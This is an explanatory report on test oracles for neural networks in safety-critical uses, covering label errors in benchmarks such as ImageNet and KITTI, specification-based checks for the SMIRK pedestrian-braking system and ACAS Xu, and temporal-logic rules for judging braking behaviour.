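# Test oracles for neural networks and the assessment of their reliability in safety-critical use

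## What is a test oracle, and why do neural networks lack one?

A test oracle is a procedure that decides whether a program's output is correct for a given input. Software testing depends on one, because running a program produces outputs but doesn't show which are correct. Engineers now use neural networks, which are trained on examples instead of programmed by hand, in cars, aircraft and medical devices, where a wrong output can injure people. For most of the tasks these networks perform, nobody has a procedure that could check every output. The argument that such a network is safe enough depends largely on counts of right and wrong outputs, so a weak oracle undermines that argument.

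In ordinary software testing, a test case pairs an input with the output that the tester expects. The tester runs the system under test (the program under examination) on that input, and the oracle compares the actual output with the expected one and returns a verdict of pass or fail. This is easy for a function that reports whether a year is a leap year, an example from *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), because anyone can look up the right answers, such as yes for 2024 and no for 1900. Patel and Hierons (2018), in *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems*, divide the oracle's job into predicting the expected outcome and comparing the actual output with it. Prediction is usually harder, because the right answer is often unknown or takes too much work to find for every test. Testers call this difficulty the oracle problem.

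### Howden, Weyuker and the oracle problem

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues' survey of research up to 2012, traces the term "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by the computer scientist William Howden. Howden later described the oracle as an "external mechanism" for checking output, in a definition that the software tester Michael Bolton quotes on his site DevelopSense. The oracle could be a table, values worked out by hand, simulation results, or just an informal description of what the program should do.

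In the early 1980s Elaine Weyuker, another computer scientist, drew attention to programs that have no such mechanism available, which she called "non-testable". People write these programs to find answers they do not already know. The label is slightly too strong, as Weyuker recognised, because a tester can often tell that a result is wrong without knowing the right one. Bolton gives the example of a program that returns 4.2 for a cosine, which must be wrong because cosines lie between −1 and 1.

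A check of this kind is a partial oracle, which settles some cases and leaves others open. Barr and colleagues formalise the idea by comparing any real oracle D with the ground truth G, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. Each returns true for behaviour it accepts. D is sound if D(a) implies G(a), so that everything it passes is correct. D is complete if G(a) implies D(a), so that it passes everything that is correct. For example, the rule that any year reported as a leap year must be divisible by 4 is complete, since every true leap year meets it, but unsound, since it also passes a program that reports 1900 as a leap year. Barr and colleagues hold that oracles cannot in general have both properties.

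Bolton goes further and argues that all oracles are fallible. A checking program may have bugs, and a reference document may be out of date. He prefers to define an oracle as a means of recognising a problem rather than as a judge of correctness. This is sensible for someone looking for bugs, who loses little by missing a few, but less satisfactory for someone measuring how often a system fails, because every wrong output the oracle misses is counted as a success.

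### Four places to find a verdict

Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications into four classes by where the oracle gets its information. The largest class, with 317 publications, covers *specified* oracles, which check outputs against a specification, a written condition that every acceptable output must meet. One early testing system used a rule about stacks, which are lists where the last item added is the first to come off. If a program adds an item to a stack and then removes the top item, the result must match the original stack, unless the stack was already full. The oracle performs both steps and compares the result with the original stack.

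Specifications are often missing or out of date, in which case testers fall back on *derived* oracles (245 publications), which use other evidence such as an earlier version of the program, its documentation, or a known relation between its outputs. Since e^a × e^−a = 1, a tester can run a program for the exponential function on 0.3 and on −0.3 and check that the two outputs multiply to 1. Such a condition, which links the outputs for two or more related inputs, is called a metamorphic relation. Testers can check it without knowing any of the correct outputs.

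*Implicit* oracles (76 publications) use facts that hold for nearly every program, such as that a crash is an error. They require no knowledge of what the program is for. Barr and colleagues note an exception: a system designed to find crashes may be behaving correctly when it crashes.

The remaining 56 publications cover cases where none of this is available and a *human* has to judge the output. Most describe ways to reduce that work or make it easier. One team paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to do it. This was feasible, but the workers needed a clear statement of the problem and enough documentation to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

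### What changes with a neural network

*Software Testing for Machine Learning* (Marijan and Gotlieb, 2022) explains that machine-learning systems are harder to test than ordinary software because they are built inductively, from data, rather than deductively, from rules. Testers of ordinary software can use the same rules that guided the programmer, but for a neural network there are usually no such rules. Engineers train networks for tasks that nobody knows how to write rules for. For example, nobody can state in terms of pixel values what makes an image show a pedestrian. Such a definition would be a complete oracle, but it would also make the network largely unnecessary.

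In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) state the ultimate safety requirement mathematically. Let F be a function that models perfect human perception and gives the right label for every possible input. The network computes a function F̂ that approximates F, and the requirement is that F̂(x) = F(x) for every input x. Sun and colleagues call this impractical because of the number of inputs and the cost of having people label them. There are more than 10^869,000 possible images of 752 by 480 pixels with 256 shades of grey per pixel. Most of those are noise that no camera will ever record, but the rest are still far too many to pay people to label.

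They use a proxy instead. Given a finite set of correctly labelled inputs, a new input passes if it lies close to one of them and the network gives both the same label. This test takes little effort and finds many errors, but it is a poor approximation of F. It only compares the network's own outputs, so a new input also passes when the network mislabels both inputs in the same way. It also cannot pass an input that lies far from all the labelled ones, even if the network labels it correctly.

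Marijan and Gotlieb put more emphasis on the non-determinism of machine-learning systems, which may return different outputs for the same input. This is true of some systems and complicates testing, but it cannot be the main reason neural networks lack an oracle. An image classifier with fixed parameters can return the same label for the same image every time, and its tester still has no independent way of knowing whether the label is right.

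Implicit oracles, which catch errors such as crashes, are little help either, because a network that fails to detect a pedestrian still returns an output of the same form as a correct one.

Some networks have a full oracle because their task is defined exactly. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) tests a language model on questions about a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of choices whose outcomes depend partly on chance. A model checker, a program that computes exact properties of such models, supplies the correct value for each state and the correct ranking of the available actions. Perception tasks have no comparable oracle outside a simulator.

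A failed test also means less for a neural network than for ordinary code, where it points to a fault that a programmer can find and repair. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, observes that a network has no such place in the code, and that research suggests testers can always find some image it gets wrong, such as a panda that it labels a gibbon. One wrong output therefore does not show that a network is defective, and the question becomes how often it fails. If errors occur in only one case out of 10,000, Wiesbrock writes, "we may well be satisfied". Whether that rate is acceptable depends on the use. A detector that processed ten images a second would process 10,000 in under 17 minutes.

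Using a neural network as the test oracle for an ordinary program, or to write that oracle, is a different subject. Examples include *Nexus* (2025) and the work reviewed in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*.

### A pedestrian detector

This report uses a car that brakes by itself for pedestrians as a running example. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built such an emergency braking system, called SMIRK, and published its code. Their paper, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), gives the whole safety argument for the system's neural-network component. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its makers stress that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle.

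SMIRK uses radar to track objects ahead of the car. When the car is less than four seconds from hitting one, the software passes the latest camera image to a neural network, which classifies whether it shows a pedestrian. If it does, a second model checks that the image resembles the training data, and a few rules screen out implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes at full power. The top-level requirement is that SMIRK shall brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

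In the simulator, the test oracle takes almost no extra work, because the software that draws the pedestrian also records which pixels belong to the figure. For images from a real road, people have to do the labelling, and they make mistakes. Suppose a labeller overlooks a woman standing in the shadow of a hedge. If the detector also misses her, its output matches the label and the oracle passes a wrong output, which is a *missed failure*. If the detector finds her, the oracle fails a correct output, which is a *false alarm*. Both terms describe errors of the oracle, not the detector's own errors of missing a person or reporting one who is not there.

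The *operational design domain* is the set of stated conditions in which a system is meant to work. SMIRK's is deliberately small, covering only single-lane asphalt roads in open countryside, in clear daytime weather, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. These conditions define what the system may encounter, but not how often. The *operational profile* adds this information as the probability distribution of the inputs in use. For SMIRK's network, the relevant inputs are the images that arrive when the radar has reported an imminent collision, a much narrower set than all the images the camera captures.

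Wiesbrock shows with a simple example why the profile matters. A classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Neither has made a mistake in any single verdict, yet neither figure holds for Germany, where there are about four cats to every three dogs and the accuracy comes to 90.7%. The *failure probability* is the chance of a wrong output on one input drawn from the operational profile. Here it is about 0.43 × 15% + 0.57 × 5%, or 9.3%, and it would change if the mix of animals changed, with no change at all in the classifier. (Papers on the subject also call it pmi or pfd.)

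SMIRK's data illustrate the difference between covering a domain and matching a profile. For each of eight simulated figures, Borg and colleagues generated 560 scenarios in which the person crosses the road and 56 in which the person walks along it. They chose the values to cover the domain systematically, which is a good way to look for weak spots. But there is no reason to think this ten-to-one ratio holds on real country roads, so an error rate averaged over these scenarios is not yet a failure probability in use.

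A wrong output is also different from a *hazard*, a situation that can lead to harm. Borg and colleagues name two hazards. In a "missed pedestrian", the car fails to brake for a person, which may well be fatal, although the driver can still intervene. In "ghost braking", the car brakes for no good reason, which can also be fatal, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. A single wrong output need not cause either hazard. SMIRK's requirements allow the network to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and to miss one frame in a run of five. At ten frames a second and 70 km/h, the car travels about two metres between frames, so an isolated miss matters little.

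Five misses in a row can create a hazard even if a single miss does not. Errors in successive frames are not independent, because the frames show the same person in the same light against the same background, and whatever hid the person in one frame will probably do so in the next. A run of five misses is therefore more likely than it would be with independent errors, when a 7% miss rate would produce one fewer than two times in a million. A hazard can also arise without any wrong output from the network, for example if the radar never reports the pedestrian and so the network never receives the image.

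### From test results to a safety claim

Using test results to argue that such a detector is fit for road use requires three inferences, each of which can be wrong even if the other two are right.

Bad labels and the choice of a pass criterion both make it hard for a tester to decide whether an output passes or fails. SMIRK, for example, has to place a pedestrian within 50 centimetres of the true position. If the tolerance were 20 centimetres, some outputs that now pass would fail.

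The next step is to estimate the failure probability from the verdicts. The test images must follow the operational profile, or the estimate must be corrected for the difference, as in the cats and dogs example. There must also be enough images. Even after a thousand passes in a row, the failure probability may be above zero, and a confidence bound gives the highest value it could plausibly have.

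Finally, someone has to turn the failure probability into a claim about deployment. This requires converting a failure rate per image into a rate of hazards, which also depends on the radar, the brakes, the driver and the tendency of errors to cluster. The claim also requires the profile to stay as it was during testing and the car to stay inside its operational design domain. SMIRK's domain excludes darkness, dirt on the sensors and a second pedestrian, so even a perfect score within it would not justify trusting the system in a town at night. Someone must also decide how many missed pedestrians are acceptable, because test results cannot determine that.

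## How far can human labels be trusted as the correct answer?

For most neural networks, the oracle is a set of test inputs that people have labelled in advance, and an output passes if it matches the label. Liem and Panichella (2020), in *Oracle Issues in Machine Learning and Where to Find Them*, point out that in ordinary testing someone independent of the programmer can write the oracle, even after the program is finished. A neural network, however, cannot be trained until someone has labelled its training data, and the test labels usually come from the same dataset. A network that matched this dataset perfectly would also reproduce its wrong labels.

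Some labels are plainly wrong, and others are for inputs on which competent people disagree. Even a label that everyone accepts may name a category that has little to do with safety.

### Wrong labels

The best-studied case is ImageNet, a collection of web photographs sorted into 1,000 categories such as "pier" and "miniature poodle". Researchers usually test on a fixed set of 50,000 of these images, each with a single label. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched this set and nine others for errors. They first used confident learning, which uses a trained classifier's predicted probabilities to estimate how often labellers confused each pair of categories, then flags the items whose recorded label looks least likely. Five Mechanical Turk workers then checked each flagged item, except in the two largest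 datasets, where they checked only a sample. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers thought it matched the item.

The share of labels found to be wrong by this method was 0.15% in MNIST (handwritten digits), 5.83% in ImageNet, and an estimated 10.12% in QuickDraw (sketches). The average over the ten datasets was 3.3%. These figures are lower bounds, because nobody checked the items the method did not flag.

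In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) re-examined all 50,000 ImageNet images and found about 12% of the labels wrong, twice the earlier figure. Seven trained annotators worked on groups of related categories, agreed on a definition for each category, and drew a box around every object that stood out at first sight. In 4,150 images, the recorded label was not among those they assigned, and another 1,886 images showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. For example, an image labelled "pier" showed a suspension bridge, and one labelled "Saharan horned viper" showed a sidewinder, a nearly identical snake. The team confirmed that it was a sidewinder by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

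The newer figure is better because people looked at every image, but it is not final. The annotators were not wildlife experts, and the suggestions they saw from other models may have influenced them. In an earlier case study of difficult images, the annotators accepted the language model GPT-4o's answer about half the time when it disagreed with theirs.

Label errors are much more common among the images that networks appear to get wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark built from images on which models fail, and estimates that about 36% of them have a wrong label. A high rate is expected, because a wrong label can make a correct output count as a failure. A tester who reviews the apparent failures will find these false alarms. The review will not find missed failures, where the network's wrong output matches a wrong label, because the oracle passed those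 outputs. Networks do repeat labellers' mistakes. On mislabelled images, Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks matched the wrong label more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected label less often.

Missing labels are the most common error in street scenes. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) relabelled four datasets, including two made for driving research, KITTI and Cityscapes. Workers marked every object they could find, others drew boxes around the marked objects, and at least 11 people voted on what each box contained. Experts then checked several hundred images from each dataset. The original labels omitted 41.5% of the visible objects in KITTI and 11.1% in Cityscapes. The new labels still omitted 11.6% and 3.8%, respectively.

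The KITTI figure overstates the labelling errors, because the dataset's makers deliberately left some regions unlabelled. It also depends heavily on what counts as an object. A loose count finds 22,710 boxes missing from KITTI. Counting only objects that are at least 40 pixels high and have at least 80% support for their class reduces the number to 961, or 2.4% of the original labels. For pedestrians alone, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) compares 896 original KITTI labels with 1,567 corrected ones, and the errors range from 4% to 76% of the original number, depending on the same two thresholds. Pedestrians who appear small are mostly far away, so whether they matter depends on how far ahead the car has to react. The safety requirement should specify that distance, but labellers usually don't know the requirement.

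These omissions can reverse a comparison between detectors. Penquitt and colleagues scored detectors by average precision, which rises when a detector finds labelled objects and falls when its detections match no label. On KITTI's original labels, YOLOv8-L scored 74.7 and Grounding DINO scored 29.2. On the new labels, they scored 26.7 and 39.4. YOLOv8-L had been trained on KITTI's own labels, and so probably on their omissions, while some of Grounding DINO's supposed false detections turned out to be real objects. Penquitt and colleagues conclude that rankings stay largely stable across their four datasets, but KITTI is a clear exception.

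Software can help to find label errors, but not reliably. The most successful method that Penquitt and colleagues tried simply lists a detector's most confident detections that match no label. On Cityscapes, it found 44% of the errors, and only 28% of the items it listed were real errors.

### Inputs on which people disagree

Some of these "errors" have no correct label to replace them. Of the 2,916 ImageNet labels that Northcutt and colleagues counted as wrong, 598 belonged to images on which no answer won a majority. In a set of film reviews labelled as positive or negative, the same was true of 552 of the 725 labels counted as wrong.

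One response to disagreement between labellers is to record their votes. If nine of 11 people see a pedestrian and two do not, the object gets a *soft label* of about 0.82 for "pedestrian". This keeps information that a single label loses, but a tester who needs a verdict still has to choose a threshold. The votes can also be biased, and adding voters does not remove a bias they all share. Penquitt and colleagues showed their voters a proposed category, and for kitchen objects in one dataset this raised the proposal's share of the vote by 16.8 percentage points, but they found no such effect in KITTI.

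Labels also depend on the instructions given to annotators. Across five attempts to relabel ImageNet, the share of images found to have more than one correct label ranged from 11.0% to 33.3%. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to label every object. They found that the result depended on how hard each person looked, so they limited the task to objects that a viewer notices immediately. In *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, a 2025 interview study of driving-perception projects, one practitioner recalled uncertainty over whether to annotate a pedestrian on a scooter at all.

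Researchers often discard the inputs on which people disagree. Northcutt and colleagues, for example, leave them out when they compute accuracy on corrected labels. This makes the remaining verdicts more trustworthy, but a car on the road still has to handle such inputs. A half-hidden person at dusk is hard for labellers and probably hard for the detector too, so discarding such images is likely to make the measured failure rate too low. For emergency braking, a cautious tester might count an object as a pedestrian even if only three of 11 voters saw one. But the oracle would then accept some detections of things that are not people, and so hide some causes of ghost braking.

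### Categories that do not fit the safety question

Liem and Panichella looked for problems in ImageNet's categories by running four well-known classifiers on the 50,000 test images. For 2,269 images (4.5%), no classifier had the recorded label among its five most probable answers. They then computed the entropy of each prediction, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the classifier gives to category i. Entropy is low when one category gets nearly all the probability and high when it is spread over many.

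High entropy in all four classifiers suggested that the image showed nothing clear. In one case the standard cropping step had removed a kneepad and left a white patch, so the networks received a different picture from the one the labeller saw. When all four gave the same answer with low entropy, this suggested that the labeller had picked a less prominent object. For example, all four classified an image labelled "bucket" as "baseball" with full confidence. Other disagreements came from the categories, which include both "laptop" and "notebook".

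Few of these cases are failures worth fixing. Liem and Panichella argue more broadly that a network could do very well on such a test and still be unfit for safety-critical use. More than 100 of the 1,000 categories are types of dog, so the categories don't reflect what a car would encounter on a road. Mistaking a miniature poodle for a standard poodle is scored as just as wrong as mistaking it for a beer bottle. Each image also has only one label, so training rewards a network for ignoring everything else in the picture. They conclude that for a use such as self-driving cars, a system with a perfect score on this test "should not exist at all", because it would have to treat ambiguous images as unambiguous.

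The argument about ImageNet has limited force because no one would approve a car based on its ImageNet score, but datasets made for driving have a milder form of the same weakness. An oracle that uses their labels fails a detector for reporting a pedestrian as a cyclist, even though the car should brake in either case. It also passes a correctly reported pedestrian whether the person is stepping into the road or standing behind a wall. SMIRK has to brake if and only if a collision is imminent, and the label "pedestrian" provides only part of the information needed to decide that.

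### Settling what a car should have done

An assessor can use the log of what happened next to judge whether a decision made on the road was right. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how to do this for a monitor that checks each manoeuvre an automated car proposes and either allows it or intervenes. The assessor first fixes a rule, independent of the monitor's output, that intervening is right if and only if carrying on would have violated a stated safety condition.

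If the monitor allowed the manoeuvre and no later intervention changed the outcome, the log shows whether the condition held. This is *factual* adjudication. If the monitor intervened, for example by braking, the log cannot show whether the car would have stayed safe anyway. The assessor then has to infer what would have happened from the data recorded before the intervention, which is *counterfactual* adjudication. Salako and Muhammad illustrate both with an invented log.

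| Entry | Speed (m/s) | Distance to object (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | Monitor's output | Right answer | Basis | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 417 | 14.9 | 24.6 | 7.4 | allow | allow | factual | pass |
| 418 | 15.1 | 23.9 | 7.6 | intervene | intervene | counterfactual | pass |
| 419 | 14.9 | 23.1 | 7.5 | intervene | intervene | counterfactual | pass |
| 420 | 14.8 | 22.4 | 7.3 | intervene | allow | counterfactual | fail |
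| 421 | 14.6 | 21.6 | 7.1 | allow | allow | factual | pass |
| 422 | 14.5 | 20.9 | 7.3 | allow | intervene | factual | fail |

The assessment covers speeds of 10 to 15 m/s, so the assessor leaves out entry 418. In entries 419 and 420, the car is about 3.1 seconds from the object and closing at almost the same speed, but intervening is right in one case and needless in the other. The difference must come from other logged data, such as the object's path, and from the model the assessor uses to project that path forward. The model may also have to predict how other road users would have reacted if the car had not braked.

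Salako and Muhammad warn that such a reconstruction is "model-dependent and may not be definitive", and they leave uncertainty about the right answers out of their own analysis. The warning matters most for needless interventions. Once a system has intervened, the assessor can normally judge only by reconstruction whether it needed to, whereas a missed intervention can show up directly in the log. For a system like SMIRK, the assessor would have to judge what would have happened without braking in every suspected case of ghost braking. Failures are also rare, so single verdicts matter. Salako and Muhammad's example has 50,000 decisions with two needless interventions and two missed ones. If using a different model reversed one of those four verdicts, the failure count would fall by a quarter.

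### Generated and altered images

Testers also make images by altering existing ones or using generative models, partly to cover conditions missing from their photographs. They usually keep the original image's label. An output that differs from that label then counts as a failure only if the new image is still a valid input for the task and the label is still correct. *AI for the Routine, Humans for the Complex* (Amini, Sabetzadeh and Nejati, 2025) gives an example of what can go wrong, in which an image generator that was supposed to add rain to a photograph of a utility pole turned the pole's fuse holders into people with umbrellas.

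In *DeepNaqqal*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise invalid images. They call an image valid if it belongs to the task's domain and a knowledgeable person could give it one of the task's labels. They used five programs that generate images to make a classifier err, and collected about 500 images for each of three tasks. Two crowd workers judged each image, and the team dropped images on which the workers disagreed. They then retrained the final layers of an existing image classifier on 70% of the judgements and measured how often it agreed with the workers on the rest. The best alternatives measure how closely an image resembles the classifier's original training data. The last column gives the average result on images from a generator not used in DeepNaqqal's training.

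| Task | DeepNaqqal | Best alternative | GPT-5.1 | DeepNaqqal, new generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.0% | 83.4% | 78.2% | 96.0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 85.9% | 79.2% | 75.2% | 81.9% |
| ImageNet photographs | 96.1% | 94.7% | 92.2% | 92.9% |

Learning from human judgements clearly works better here than measuring resemblance, at least for familiar generators. But DeepNaqqal disagrees with people on about one image in seven for house numbers, and on about one in four for one unfamiliar generator. The test was also narrow, since every image was meant to show either the digit 5 or a pizza. Besides knowing whether an image is valid, a tester needs to know whether its original label still applies. If a generator turns a 5 into a clear 6, the image is valid by this definition, but a network that correctly classifies it as a 6 would be marked wrong under the old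 label.

Amini and colleagues' method, OPAL, divides labelling between people and classifiers. People label part of the dataset, and three classifiers train on some of those labels. Each classifier then gives every remaining image a label and a confidence θ. OPAL accepts the label if all three classifiers agree and ω₁θ₁ + ω₂θ₂ + ω₃θ₃ > 1, and otherwise sends the image to a person. An optimisation program uses labelled images held back from training to choose the weights ω that minimise human labelling while keeping accuracy on those images above a chosen target.

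OPAL labelled 98.8% of images correctly across seven datasets when its accuracy target was 100% and people labelled 15–35% of the images at the start. In total, people had to label 44.4% of the images. With the same amount of manual work, none of the four competing methods averaged more than 95.3% accuracy. Amini and colleagues also used OPAL to judge whether altered images were valid. On average, it needed 28.8% less manual work than earlier validation methods and was 4.5% more accurate.

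Amini and colleagues simulated the manual labelling in these experiments with the datasets' existing labels. The "human" labels were therefore correct by definition, and all the errors were among the automatic labels, about 2.2% of which were wrong. Real labellers would add mistakes. When an independent person labelled 1,936 images that OPAL had got wrong, their answer also differed from the recorded label for 561 of them, though some of those recorded labels may be wrong. Even taken at face value, an error rate of 1.2% in the labels is 120 times the failure rate of one in 10,000 that a tester might hope to demonstrate.

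## How are rules and specifications turned into oracles?

A label gives the right answer for one input, while a specification can cover many inputs, including ones that nobody has labelled. Most specifications for neural networks have the form "if the input satisfies φ, the output must satisfy ψ". Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, writes this as φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)), where x is the input and N(x) is the network's output. A network obeys the rule if this holds for every possible x.

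To use such a rule as an oracle, a tester first evaluates φ on the input. If φ is false, the rule does not apply and the test gives no verdict. If φ is true, the output passes if ψ holds and fails otherwise. Suppose φ is "a pedestrian is in the car's path" and ψ is "the car does not accelerate". A test on an empty road satisfies the rule automatically but provides no evidence about the network, so the tester should count only tests where φ is true.

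### From a safety requirement to an executable check

SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. A tester cannot apply this requirement directly to an image, so Borg and colleagues derived checks from it in several steps.

They first split the "if and only if" rule in two. The "if" half became a requirement that the network identify pedestrians whenever the radar gives a time to collision of less than 4 seconds. They took this threshold from an earlier braking system and confirmed it by calculating braking distances at different speeds. The "only if" half became a requirement to reject false detections that do not resemble the training data. This is a loose translation, because a traffic cone that the detector mistakes for a person may also resemble the training data closely enough to be accepted. The car would then brake for the cone even though the network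 met the requirement as written.

The next step added numerical requirements. Besides the 7% limit on missed pedestrians, the network may produce at most one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres, and its accuracy over that distance must reach 93%. The 93% comes from a worked example in AMLAS, a published method for arguing that machine-learning components are safe. Borg and colleagues checked that it was realistic for SMIRK, but meeting a realistic threshold does not necessarily make a system safe.

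These are rates, but a tester also needs a verdict for each image. The simulator supplies the true box around the pedestrian, and the detector returns its own box if its confidence is high enough. The check computes the intersection over union (IoU) of the two boxes, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If the true box measures 40 by 100 pixels and the detector's box measures 20 by 60 and lies inside it, the IoU is 1,200 / 4,000 = 0.3. SMIRK's check requires at least 0.5, so this detection fails.

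| Level | φ | ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Car | A collision with a pedestrian is imminent | SMIRK brakes |
| Network | The radar reports a collision in under 4 s, and the object is a pedestrian | The network identifies a pedestrian |
| Single image | The simulator has drawn a pedestrian | The detector's box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box |

The last check is easy to run, but it no longer matches the first. Borg and colleagues show two detections that fail it, with IoUs of 0.3 and 0.4, although both boxes are on the pedestrian and braking would have been right if the person had been on a collision course. In one of them, something below the figure's arm, probably a single pixel, had made the true box much larger. The definitions also count an image as a miss only if the detector returns no box at all, and they count a box with too little overlap as a false detection, so the miss rate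 would not rise if the detector overlooked the person and marked a bush.

Borg and colleagues therefore also tested the whole system. From 2,430 combinations of position, speed, angle and clothing, they chose 25 pedestrian scenarios in which every pair of settings occurs at least once. In each, the car would hit the pedestrian unless SMIRK braked, so the oracle only has to check whether it braked. In 13 more scenarios, the object is a simple shape such as a cone, and SMIRK must not brake. The simulator can show what would have happened without braking, which an assessor would have to reconstruct from real driving logs.

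### Ranges and physical consistency

Some rules apply whatever the input shows, so their input condition φ is always true and the tester needs only the output. For example, a detector's bounding box must lie inside the image. SMIRK uses a rule of this kind to reject detections of pedestrians in mid-air.

Even simple rules need a carefully chosen tolerance. Pedestrians in SMIRK's domain move at less than 15 km/h, or about 42 centimetres between frames, so a test could limit how far a person moves from one frame to the next, after allowing for the car's own motion. SMIRK's requirements let each reported position be wrong by up to 50 centimetres, so two acceptable positions could be 1.42 metres apart. A limit below that would produce false alarms.

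Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022), in *ROAD-R*, wrote rules of this kind for a driving dataset in which each bounding box has labels for the road user, its actions and its location. According to *Spatiotemporal Event Graphs for Dynamic Scene Understanding* (2023), there are 243 rules, such as that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. They leave out rules that people sometimes break, such as that pedestrians cross at crossings. Predictions from six models that were leading at the time violated the rules in more than 90% of cases, and these violations could be detected without labels.

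The rules can also expose bad labels. *Spatiotemporal Event Graphs* reports that the dataset's makers verified each rule on every labelled box, but *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) reports that the training data break some of the rules, including the rule that a vehicle cannot be both approaching and moving away. Checking the labels against the rules before using the labels as an oracle would find such contradictions with little effort.

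Giunchiglia and colleagues also used the rules to build models whose outputs are guaranteed to obey them. This may well improve a model, but the rules can then no longer be used to test it, because it cannot fail them. The model can still be wrong, for example if it first reports a light as both red and green and then drops the correct colour to satisfy the rules.

### The ACAS Xu rules

Rules are easiest to write when the network's inputs are already meaningful quantities. The best-known examples concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers stored the advice for each situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and researchers explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives the distance, bearing and heading of the other aircraft (the intruder) and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores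 five options: "clear of conflict", which means no turn, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The option with the lowest score becomes the advice.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, published ten rules for these networks. Property 3 covers an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching. Its φ is true when all of the following hold:

- The distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet.
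- The intruder's bearing is within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead.
- The intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own is at least 3.10 radians, where π would mean exactly opposite.
- The aircraft's own speed is at least 980 feet per second, and the intruder's is at least 960.

Its ψ requires that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score, so the network has to advise a turn. The rule applies to 42 of the 45 networks. The other three cover cases in which the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least another minute or so. A computer can evaluate φ exactly, because every quantity in it is an input to the network or determines which network is in use.

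All 42 networks obeyed property 3, but Katz and colleagues found a violation of property 8. This rule applies when the aircraft are far apart vertically and the previous advice was "weak left", and it requires the network to repeat that advice or give "clear of conflict". On one input, the network did neither and also disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the network was to be retrained to correct it.

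Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks it applied to. The networks turned out to have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, and this behaviour was later judged acceptable. Either the rule was wrong and the failures were false alarms, or the standard was lowered. Revising a rule after a failure is often reasonable, but a tester who does so every time will end up with a rule that the network cannot fail.

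### Behaviour over time

A rule about a single output cannot express a braking requirement, because the requirement concerns a sequence of events. *Signal temporal logic* is a notation for rules about quantities that change over time, such as speed and distance. It adds operators such as "always" and "eventually", each with a time window, to ordinary conditions such as "the distance is more than 0.5 metres". *PerceMon* (2021) notes that engineers use it widely to test and monitor control systems.

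The logic gives a numerical margin, often called *robustness*, as well as a verdict. The margin of "x > c" at one moment is x − c. For "always", it is the smallest margin in the window, since one bad moment breaks the rule. For "eventually", it is the largest, since one good moment is enough to satisfy the rule. A positive margin means the rule holds, and a negative one means it fails.

Suppose a person steps into the road 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h). The car starts braking half a second later, at 8 m/s².

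| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Braking (m/s²) | Distance − 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 20.00 | 14 | 0 | 19.50 |
| 0.5 | 13.00 | 14 | 8 | 12.50 |
| 1.0 | 7.00 | 10 | 8 | 6.50 |
| 1.5 | 3.00 | 6 | 8 | 2.50 |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 8 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The first rule is that the distance must stay above 0.5 metres for 2.5 seconds. Its margin is the smallest value in the last column, 0.25 metres, so the car passes narrowly. The second rule is that braking must exceed 6 m/s² at some point in the first half second. The margins in that window are 0 − 6 = −6 and 8 − 6 = 2. The larger is 2, so the car passes again.

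Now suppose the detector misses the person in one more image, which delays braking by a tenth of a second. The car travels another 1.4 metres before it starts to slow down, and it hits the person at about 3 m/s. The distance falls to zero and the first margin to −0.5. The second margin drops from 2 to −6, because the braking now starts after the deadline. The earlier value of 2 could not show how close the car came to braking too late, because it measures only how hard the car braked. Margins in different units also cannot be compared directly, so a tester who wants one figure for both rules has to decide how many metres are worth one m/s² of braking.

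For a detector, the signals are lists of objects, which ordinary signal temporal logic does not handle. PerceMon uses an extended logic that can refer to each object's identity, class, confidence and box. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) presents another, which covers the geometric relations between objects and how they change, in images or in three dimensions. With such a logic, a tester can require that any pedestrian detected with high confidence appears again in the next frame, in an overlapping box. This rule needs no labels and catches detections that flicker on and off. But a detector that misses the person in every frame also passes, because the rule depends only on the detector's own output.

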